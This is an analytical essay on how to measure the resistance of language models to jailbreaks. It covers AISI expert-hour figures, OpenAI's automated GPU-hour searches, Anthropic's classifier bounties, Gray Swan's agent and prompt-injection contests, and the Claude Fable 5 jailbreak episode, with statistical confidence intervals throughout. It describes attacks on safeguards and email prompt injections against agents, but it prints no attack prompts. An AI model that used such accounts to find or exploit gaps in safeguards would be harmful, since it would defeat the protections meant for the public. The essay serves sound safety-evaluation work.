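They suggest a developer could also repeat the forecast after release, using the queries people actually send, to estimate how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. Regular updates would pick up gradual changes in what attackers try, but would give no warning of a new method that works the first time someone uses it.

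## Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak

A skilled attacker may spend hours studying a model before sending a message that works, so counting messages leaves out much of the effort. AISI instead records how long its own experts work before they find a universal jailbreak.

The 40-fold difference in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 comes from two leading systems, which AISI did not name, released six months apart. The testers tried to get help with biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. They needed 10 minutes to break the older system and over 7 hours for the newer one. The better defences slowed the testers down, but the two jailbreaks performed similarly.

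AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, so their times avoid the distortion in medians and averages that occurs when researchers leave out failures.

AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. Greater general ability doesn't seem to be the main cause. Models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Davies recalled that people once expected smarter models to detect attacks and refuse, but his team has not yet seen this become the main source of improvement.

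AISI defined success differently across its comparisons. For the two systems above, a jailbreak had to make the model comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In its other comparisons, a jailbreak also had to produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

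### Recall and discovery

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours measure different kinds of work. The testers spent the 10 minutes recalling a public attack they already knew and applying it to the older system, whereas they spent the 7 hours developing a new jailbreak for the newer one.

The 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing the public attack, much as the Chalmers students' hours didn't include the work of writing the programs they borrowed. If inventing the attack had taken 20 hours, the older system would have taken longer to break from scratch than the newer one, even though AISI's figures make the older system look 40 times easier to break.

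However, attackers can use other people's work, so 10 minutes is a reasonable estimate of how long an expert who knew the public attack would have needed to break the older system. The 7 hours apply only to the first person to break the newer system. If that person published the jailbreak and the developer didn't block it, the next attacker might need only 10 minutes.

Some of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from developers blocking attacks that had become public. Blocking these attacks is useful because most people who want to misuse a model will try public attacks first. But the increase doesn't show that new attacks have become 40 times harder to find.

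In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government described the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That wording suggests an old and a new version of the same product, but AISI's own description mentions only two leading systems, which may have come from different developers. The government added that the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use.

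### What two times can show

The figures for the two systems probably come from one search each. AISI's caption refers to "an expert red-teamer" (someone who attacks a system to test it) and doesn't mention repeated searches. According to a general note in the report, AISI ran each evaluation task ten times per model unless a caption states otherwise. That is very unlikely to apply here, since a tester who has found a jailbreak can't discover it again. Davies also describes a single attack on each model.

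Suppose the hazard is constant, so that each time is one draw from an exponential distribution. If both systems had the same true mean, the probability that the newer system's time would be more than x times the older system's is

1/(1 + x).

For x = 39, this is 1/40, or 2.5%. The probability of an equally large difference in the other direction is also 2.5%, so the observed ratio will be within a factor of 39 of the true ratio in 95% of cases. The observed ratio is 420 minutes divided by 10 minutes, or 42, so the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 42/39 to 42 · 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600.

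On this assumption, the newer system was probably harder to jailbreak, but the times are compatible with a difference of 10% or of more than a thousandfold. The single time of 7 hours for the newer system gives a 95% interval for its mean of about 1.9 to 280 hours. For one expert working eight hours a day, that is between a quarter of a working day and seven working weeks.

A few more searches would greatly narrow the interval for the ratio. With five independent searches of each system and the same averages, it would run from about 11 to about 160, and with ten, from about 17 to about 100. For the searches to be independent, the testers could not share ideas.

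The exponential assumption may exaggerate the uncertainty. If a tester has to complete four steps in a row, each taking an exponentially distributed time with the same mean, the total varies less, and single searches would give an interval of about 9 to 190. Applying a known attack probably takes a fairly predictable time too, and treating the 10 minutes as exact gives an interval of about 11 to 1,700. But testers differ in skill, so the times vary more than they would under a constant hazard.

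The testers also had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer system, presumably because the public ones they knew did not work well enough. Regardless of how long the work took, this supports AISI's claim that some safeguards improved, though it doesn't support a precise multiple.

### Differences between harms and developers

Davies gives two more comparisons in his talk. On one model, his team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to these figures, as if each came from a single search:

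| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Observed ratio | 95% interval for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 42 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| Other harms and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 0.8 to 1,200 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 0.3 to 390 |

The last two intervals include 1, so single searches could produce these differences even if the true means were equal. If Davies was summarising several searches, the real uncertainty is smaller.

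The difference between biology and other harms is easier to believe because it has known causes. According to AISI, some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category of request. Developers can also block a category more easily if it has few legitimate uses. Even within a category, AISI found gaps, and models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The time to first success for the same model could be 5 hours if only biological misuse counts, 10 minutes if other harms count, and no time if any prohibited answer counts. Davies thinks this explains why reports about a new model often seem to conflict. A developer may publish strong results against biological misuse while people on social media quickly post toxic replies from the same model.

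The differences between developers also make the 40-fold figure harder to interpret. If models available at the same time differ by a factor of ten, some of the change over six months could come from comparing a careless developer with a careful one. AISI similarly notes that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and requests one measures.

Users can download an open-weight model, run it themselves and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. A summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found that they took about as little time to jailbreak as the less well protected closed models.

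Davies called the time needed to attack a model a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

### Skill, access and practice

AISI measures how long professionals take to break safeguards. It expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. The figures are therefore most relevant to skilled attackers, and are relevant to novices only once someone has published a working jailbreak.

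Testers may also have information that a public attacker lacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have this feedback. An equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours and could lose an account, because OpenAI can suspend users whose activity looks dangerous.

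AISI doesn't state what access its testers had to the two systems in the 40-fold comparison. If they could see the classifiers' decisions for one system but not the other, some of the difference in hours would come from the access rather than the safeguards.

The testers also improve with practice. By the time of Davies's talk, his team had been testing models from most of the leading developers for two years, and he said it came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI values private testers who have worked on many of its launches because they do not have to start from scratch.

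Suppose a new model is four times as hard to break as the last one, but the testers have become four times as fast. The hours stay the same, and a reader might conclude that the safeguards had not improved. The unchanged figure would still be correct as a measure of how long the model will resist current attackers. AISI could measure the safeguards alone by attacking the old model again with its new methods, if the developer had kept a copy with the original safeguards.

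### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but it had not announced a second one on its blog by 26 October 2026. Newer results come from tests of individual models and mostly concern cyber misuse, so they don't extend the comparison for biology.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April 2026. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also worked in longer exchanges in which the model used software tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

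OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours therefore apply to the safeguards before these updates. The same testers might have needed days to break the final version, or only a small change to their jailbreak.

AISI and OpenAI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI tried again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, and OpenAI said these were "often developed within hours". Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and they did not appear to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

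Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Blocking a few jailbreaks makes the next success take much longer only if the remaining ones are harder to find. If a model has 50 similar weaknesses and the developer fixes three, an attacker who discovers them at random needs, on average, only about 6% longer to find one.

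OpenAI says the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The published times show no comparable increase, since AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often "hours" for GPT-5.6. But "hours" could mean anything from two hours to a full day, and the testers may have had better access or better methods the second time. They had also just spent several rounds learning how these safeguards behaved.

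Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They saw the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before the launch. OpenAI reports the calendar time but not the number of testers, the hours they worked or the time to the first universal jailbreak, so a reader can't tell whether the testing took 200 expert hours or 5,000.

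### Computing time as a measure of effort

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. This is a goal for the time to first successful attack, although OpenAI does not set a number of hours.

OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. It counts these hours in units based on the Nvidia A100, a chip that runs AI models. The search would take one A100 about 80 years, or a thousand of them 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, it would cost $1.4 million.

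OpenAI gives the total length of the search, 700,000 hours, but not the time to the first universal jailbreak or the number found. The first might have appeared after 500 hours or after 500,000. The search averaged 7,000 hours per jailbreak if it found 100, and 350,000 if it found two.

The researchers tested the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can require using software tools hundreds of times. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched on, an attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure dropped to 0%.

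The 0% applies to an attack that OpenAI already knew about, like the low scores that developers had reported for the published defences. To measure how much harder the next jailbreak would be to find, OpenAI could repeat the search against the improved safeguards and record the GPU hours until it succeeded. If the first search took 50,000 GPU hours to find a universal jailbreak and the second took 200,000, an attacker using that method would need four times as many GPU hours as before.

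GPU hours have some advantages over expert hours. A developer can repeat an automated search many times, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. Ten runs would give an uncertainty interval for the time to success, which a single expert's time cannot. However, the program will miss ideas that a person would think of, and its results become less useful as search methods improve.

Nobody has established how many GPU hours equal one expert hour. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, while OpenAI's machines used the equivalent of decades of GPU time. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a reliable rate, because the testers may have used automated tools themselves, and the machines kept searching after their first success. An attacker can also replace one kind of effort with the other. If a new tool cuts the expert's work from seven hours to one but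 uses 10,000 GPU hours, the model looks seven times weaker on AISI's measure, although only an attacker who can afford the computing can use the tool.

### GPT-6 Astra

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's fixed cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction by a factor of almost five.

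If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed, instead of 2.4. But the remaining 8.5% success rate could also come from a few jailbreaks that work every time.

The company also checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), ran new automated searches with its latest attack programs. Neither announcement gives the number of expert hours or GPU hours these tests took. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models, OpenAI kept the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. Testers who had learned how those safeguards behaved could therefore start with an advantage, even though the models were new.

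In Astra's system card, OpenAI gives the number of failed attempts for one test. An automated attacker used prompt injections in emails to try to take control of dots, which are agents powered by Astra that handle email and other work for users. The attacker used the outcome of each failure to improve the next attempt. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 separate chains and never succeeded.

None of the 100 chains of attempts succeeded, so the observation is censored, meaning the number of attempts needed is known only to exceed the number made. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% lower bound on the expected number needed would be about 880. But attempts within a chain build on each other, so counting chains is safer. The result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% per chain, so an attacker who ran a few dozen chains might still succeed.

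Human testers found weaknesses in dots. OpenAI changed its rules for when the agents must ask the user's permission, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI considered the release acceptable because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. It did not say how many hours the testers spent finding the weaknesses.

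## Public contests and bounties that time the first success

AISI's testers often know more about a model's safeguards than an outsider would. A contest is closer to an ordinary release because it lets outsiders attack the system. The organisers open it at a known hour, state what counts as success and offer a prize. After a real release, nobody agrees in advance on what counts as a successful attack, and whoever succeeds may keep quiet.

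### The price of a break

The prize amount can also measure security. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability. If a company offers $10,000 for the first working break and somebody accepts, the cost to break is at most $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the same break for that price.

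To find a lower bound on the cost of finding a break, the company pays for and repairs each new break until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another break for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so a lack of reports suggests that the next one would cost more than the reward to find. Schechter also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time so that the company doesn't overpay. A tester who can find a flaw for $3,000 might want to wait until the reward reaches $8,000, but another tester who can find it for $4,000 would claim the money first.

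The lower bound fails if a jailbreak is worth more kept secret than reported. A gang that expects to earn $200,000 from a jailbreak won't report it for $20,000. The bound also fails if only the first finder gets paid, because a contestant who thinks she has a one in five chance of being first will value a $20,000 prize at $4,000. A developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, so the reports may never stop.

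The upper bound assumes the finder would sell to a criminal at the same price. Many hobbyists would refuse at any price, so a criminal may have to pay more than the reward.

### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are programs that Anthropic trains to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype in a closed bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and asked them to find a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions.

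One report initially looked like a successful attack, but a software error had let part of a reply through after the classifier flagged it. The researchers did not count it because they were testing the classifiers. It should count for a deployed system, because an attacker doesn't care which part failed.

Anthropic then opened a public demonstration on 3 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

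| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question, out of 13,960 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 (over 10,000 for all users) |
| Chats | Not given | Over 300,000 (over 800,000 for all users) |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| First to pass every question | Nobody | On the sixth day |
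| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The hours are uncertain. For the closed bounty, the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

### Why the results differ

The system in the closed bounty lasted two months under about 80 hours of effort a day, and the one in the demonstration lasted less than a week under about 530. The two systems faced similar total amounts of attacking, so the one that lasted longer did not necessarily resist attack better.

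Chance could also explain why only the public found a universal jailbreak. If finding one takes 3,700 hours on average and the hazard is constant, the closed bounty had a 28% chance of finding none in its 4,720 hours. Chance is less likely to explain why four public participants passed every question and no one in the closed bounty did. At the public rate of one such participant per 925 hours, the closed bounty would have had only a 0.6% chance of producing none.

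The demonstration probably used a different system from the prototype. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and a filter that blocks so many harmless requests will also stop many attacks. The demonstration's system was probably closer to an improved version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

The tasks and rewards differed too. The closed bounty had more questions on a wider range of topics, and for most of the programme participants could resubmit a jailbreak only once after receiving feedback. In the demonstration, participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. The closed bounty also paid for partial success, so a participant with six answers could take the money and stop.

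If the hazard had been constant and effort had been spread evenly over the week, all four full passes would have had a 0.7% chance of coming in the last two days. Contestants needed time to work through the questions, and the prize may have attracted more effort after the third day. The average rate for the whole week therefore probably understates how quickly successes would have come in a second week.

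Before the demonstration, the researchers had tested the improved version on a fixed set of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without classifiers. No single jailbreak method in the test got the model to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but the public found one within a week of the demonstration's start.

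Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Counting partial jailbreaks would make the time to first success much shorter, since 339 people got at least one answer in the demonstration. Sharma and colleagues required a universal jailbreak because they were mainly worried about non-experts, who would need reliable help with most steps of a complicated process.

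Schechter's argument implies that breaking the demonstration system cost at most $20,000, because someone accepted that amount for a universal jailbreak. But at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 3,700 hours of work would cost $185,000. The two advertised prizes totaled $30,000, or about $8 per hour worked, which means many people must have taken part for fun or reputation. A criminal who had to hire the same people would probably pay far more than $20,000.

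Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration. After a real release, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as they appeared, which would lengthen the time to first success. But attacks on a released model have no deadline, and the model may attract many more attackers.

### The successor system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in similar bounties with eight questions each. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it got the system to answer all eight.

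| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 27 hours (average, universal) |
| One classifier that reads question and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 hours (average, high-risk) |
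| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The discovery time of 30 hours includes only the work of the person who found it, and the total for all participants is almost 60 times as long.

The final system may be stronger than the previous generation, but this test was too short to confirm it. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. For universal jailbreaks, 1,736 hours without a success gives a 95% lower bound of about 580 hours on the expected time. The 2025 demonstration had one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, so this result doesn't show that the new system would last longer.

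The case for the final system is stronger because it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier.

### The Gray Swan agent competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a larger contest with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools. The organisers defined 44 harmful behaviours, such as revealing another patient's medical records. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, and they got every model to perform every behaviour at least once.

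Gray Swan (2025) reported that contestants succeeded in 1.47% of attempts (one in 68) against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the most resistant model, and in 6.49% (one in 15) against Llama 3.3 70B, the least resistant. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a second success by the same person on the same model and behaviour earned no extra points, so contestants had a reason to move on. The averages are therefore a reasonable guide to how many attempts a contestant needed, and they include the attempts of those who failed.

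The five leading contestants each had 924 successes, or 21 models times 44 behaviours, so they had apparently broken everything that counted towards the score. Gray Swan ranked them by speed. It also offered $300 to the first person to break a model on all the behaviours introduced in a given week. The organisers therefore recorded when people succeeded, but the published ranking of models uses success rates. The time of the first success for each model and behaviour would have measured more directly how long the model lasted.

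The sponsors paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per successful attack. It costs little to break a model that fails in one attempt in 68, even when people have to write every attack by hand, as the rules required.

Some of the successes were mistakes by the automatic judges, which accepted attacks that met the wording of a rule without producing the behaviour the organisers intended. Contestants could appeal wrongful rejections but had no reason to appeal wrongful acceptances, so the errors probably made the models look weaker than they were.

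### Reusing attacks on other models

After the contest, the researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single query was enough for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. For most models, ten queries were enough for nearly all the behaviours. The paper's statement that most agents fail within 10 to 100 queries refers to these selected attacks, so it doesn't count the work of inventing them.

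Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 58% of behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. A new model can be easy to break on its first day because people have already attacked related models. Clark and colleagues similarly found that reusing old code in software shortened the time to the first known vulnerability.

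Transfer also means that models don't fail independently. If each of five models has a 10% chance of failing in its first week, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. If the same attack works on all five or on none, the chance is 10%, but a company's backup model will fail whenever its main model does.

### Capability and resistance

In this contest, scores on GPQA, a science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097, according to FAR.AI, which published the talk by Davies). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so more capable models were slightly more resistant.

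With about 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.66, so the result is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. It still counts against relying on greater ability alone to make a model safe. Zou and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but quite different resistance to attack, and that newer models were hardly more resistant than older ones.

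The correlation doesn't show what would happen if a developer made the same model more capable and changed nothing else. The models came from companies that spend different amounts on safeguards, and Davies himself called GPQA a flawed measure of ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found that more capable targets were harder to break, though its attackers were language models.

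### A follow-up contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest in which an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (one success per 200 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about one per 12).

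For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This fits the constant rate in the formula 1/(rp), unlike the late successes against Anthropic's classifiers. But the totals combine many people and 41 scenarios, which the organisers released in waves. If contestants got better at old scenarios while new ones appeared, the overall rate could stay level even though the hazard for each scenario was rising.

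Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information outsiders usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made ChatGPT agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. A team that used several jailbreaks to get all ten answers could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes, and testing began on 16 September 2025. The winning prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

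OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the number of questions to five. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In July 2026 the company turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

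The July announcement doesn't report whether anyone won an earlier prize, so the bounties provide no public time to first success. OpenAI also gave no reason for raising the reward, so the increase may not be an example of Schechter's rising price. Perhaps nobody had found a universal jailbreak for $25,000, or perhaps the company wanted more applicants. Even if nobody had claimed the old prize, the models and the number of questions changed between programmes, so the rewards don't form a single price series.

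OpenAI could make the bounties useful as measurements by publishing the start date, the number of active participants, the hours they spent and the date of the first success. It wouldn't have to reveal the jailbreak.

### Who takes part

A contest's result depends on who enters it. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage system, the third in the table, and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty found some, but needed considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have overstated the system's security.

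If one person in 2,000 can break a system within a week, a random group of 183 has a 9% chance of including such a person, while a group of 13,960 almost certainly includes one. Organisers can improve the odds by inviting skilled people, as Anthropic did. A bigger crowd mostly adds beginners, and in the public demonstration only 2.4% of users got past at least one question.

People who want to use a jailbreak have good reason not to enter a contest, since entering would reveal their method to the developer. Some of the best attackers may also stay out because the prize is too small or because, as in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the rules forbid automation. When nobody wins, it's hard to tell whether the system is strong or the people who could have broken it didn't enter. A confirmed success is much better evidence, because it shows that at least one person could break the system under the contest's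 conditions.

Contestants also choose what to attack, which can distort comparisons between models. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and effectively randomised which model each participant saw first. Most models then attracted 130 to 160 attackers, though a few skilled people still strongly influenced the results.

The attackers and their methods also change from one contest to the next. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its prompt-injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026. Including the same old model in every round would help separate improvements in the attackers from changes in the models, as retesting an old model would for AISI.

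## Claude Fable 5 after release in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, just after contestants had spent weeks attacking safeguards much like the model's. Anthropic announced that the contestants had found no universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model because of a narrower jailbreak, a kind the announcement had not ruled out.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners but released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that external bounty testing found no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours", though AISI had made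 progress towards one. It says Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

### From release to withdrawal and back

Within hours of the release, the bug bounty company 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5. Eleven worked, according to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026).

Within about two days, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model as well, and posted screenshots of answers on chemistry, explosives and other subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of these answers, and that the rest contained only general information already public. It also said that getting past the model's own refusals does not switch off the classifiers, which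 run separately. SecurityWeek did not report an independent check of either account.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) points out that security teams use such demonstrations to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The US think tank CNAS (2026) described reports that several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and noted that people still disagreed about how serious the problem was.

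At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a widely used model over one narrow potential jailbreak.

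Anthropic then trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended.

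### What 1,000 hours without a success can rule out

The 1,000 hours are Anthropic's estimate. According to its *System Card* (2026), the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, and the company believed these took "on the order of 1,000 hours", or an average of 36 seconds each. Contestants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards similar to those of Fable 5. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

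Suppose people discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per attacker hour. The probability of finding none in H hours is then e^(−λH). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a test of 1,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of finding none:

e^(−1,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/1,000 ≈ 0.003.

The bounty result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of attacks. At that upper rate, if the public spent 500 hours a day attacking the model, it would find an average of 1.5 universal jailbreaks a day, the first after 16 hours on average. The assumed 500 hours is close to the 530 a day that people spent on Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration.

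The true rate may be far lower than 3 per 1,000 hours, or even zero. But if attackers spend a total of 500 hours a day, a developer would need about 45,000 hours of testing without a success to show that the expected time is at least 30 days. Even if the expected time is 30 days, there is a 63% chance that somebody succeeds within 30 days. To show that this chance is at most 10%, the developer would need about 430,000 hours of testing without a success.

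The calculation assumes that an hour of public attacking is as productive as an hour in the bounty. Suppose experts find a universal jailbreak once every 100 hours on average, and nobody else finds any. If experts contributed only 10 of the 1,000 bounty hours, there was a 90% chance that nobody would find one during the bounty. If experts then contribute 50 of the 500 hours the public spends each day, the first success takes two days on average. The first success could also take longer than calculated, because a large public includes many beginners.

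Contestants faced restrictions that users of the released model did not. They had no API access (which lets programs send requests directly), so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although attackers learn and Anthropic updates its classifiers.

The results for Fable 5 itself are much less informative. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private bounty succeeded, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15% per submission, compared with 0.003% per attempt in the public bounty. If a submission took as long as an attempt, the private bounty amounted to about 20 hours of work, and the upper bound is 150 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours.

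Professional testers got further than most contestants. AISI's team had a jailbreak for single cyber questions within a few hours of getting access. After about two more days, the team sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch version of the safeguards. It then got Opus 4.8, with those safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on one ransomware task and failed.

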